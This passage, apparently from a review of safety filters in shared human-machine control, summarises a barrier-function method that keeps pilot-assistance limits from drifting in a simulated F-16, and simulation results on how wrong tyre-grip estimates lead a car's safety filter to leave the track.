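*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) deals with a similar feedback loop in aircraft. Some assistants set their authority according to the pilot's workload, but faulty assistance changes the workload and can therefore change its own limits. The paper's system calculates what the workload would be without assistance and bases the limits on that. It filters only the assistance, so it can always satisfy the limits by switching the assistance off. In a simulated F-16, the system stopped the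 limits from drifting when the assistance was unsafe. But the calculation requires a model of the pilot and the path the pilot is trying to follow, and filtering only the assistance cannot stop the pilot's own mistakes.

Errors in the safe set affect the whole system. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues simulated a filter with incorrect estimates of tyre grip, using a controller that always drove the car off the track when there was no filter. The true friction coefficient was 0.92, and the car stayed on the track when the filter's estimate was right. It left the track in 40 per cent of runs when the estimate was 0.20 too low and in 43 per cent when it was 0.20 too high. With an error of 0.30, it did so in about 90 per cent. Underestimating grip was also dangerous because the filter's overcautious commands could themselves take the car off the track.

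On a more slippery surface, with a friction coefficient of 0.72, overestimating the grip by 0.20 led to failures in 73 per cent of runs, while underestimating it by the same amount did so in 17 per cent. An assistant that inferred the driver's goal perfectly would still be exposed to these errors, because the filter would check the assistant's commands against the same wrong estimate.
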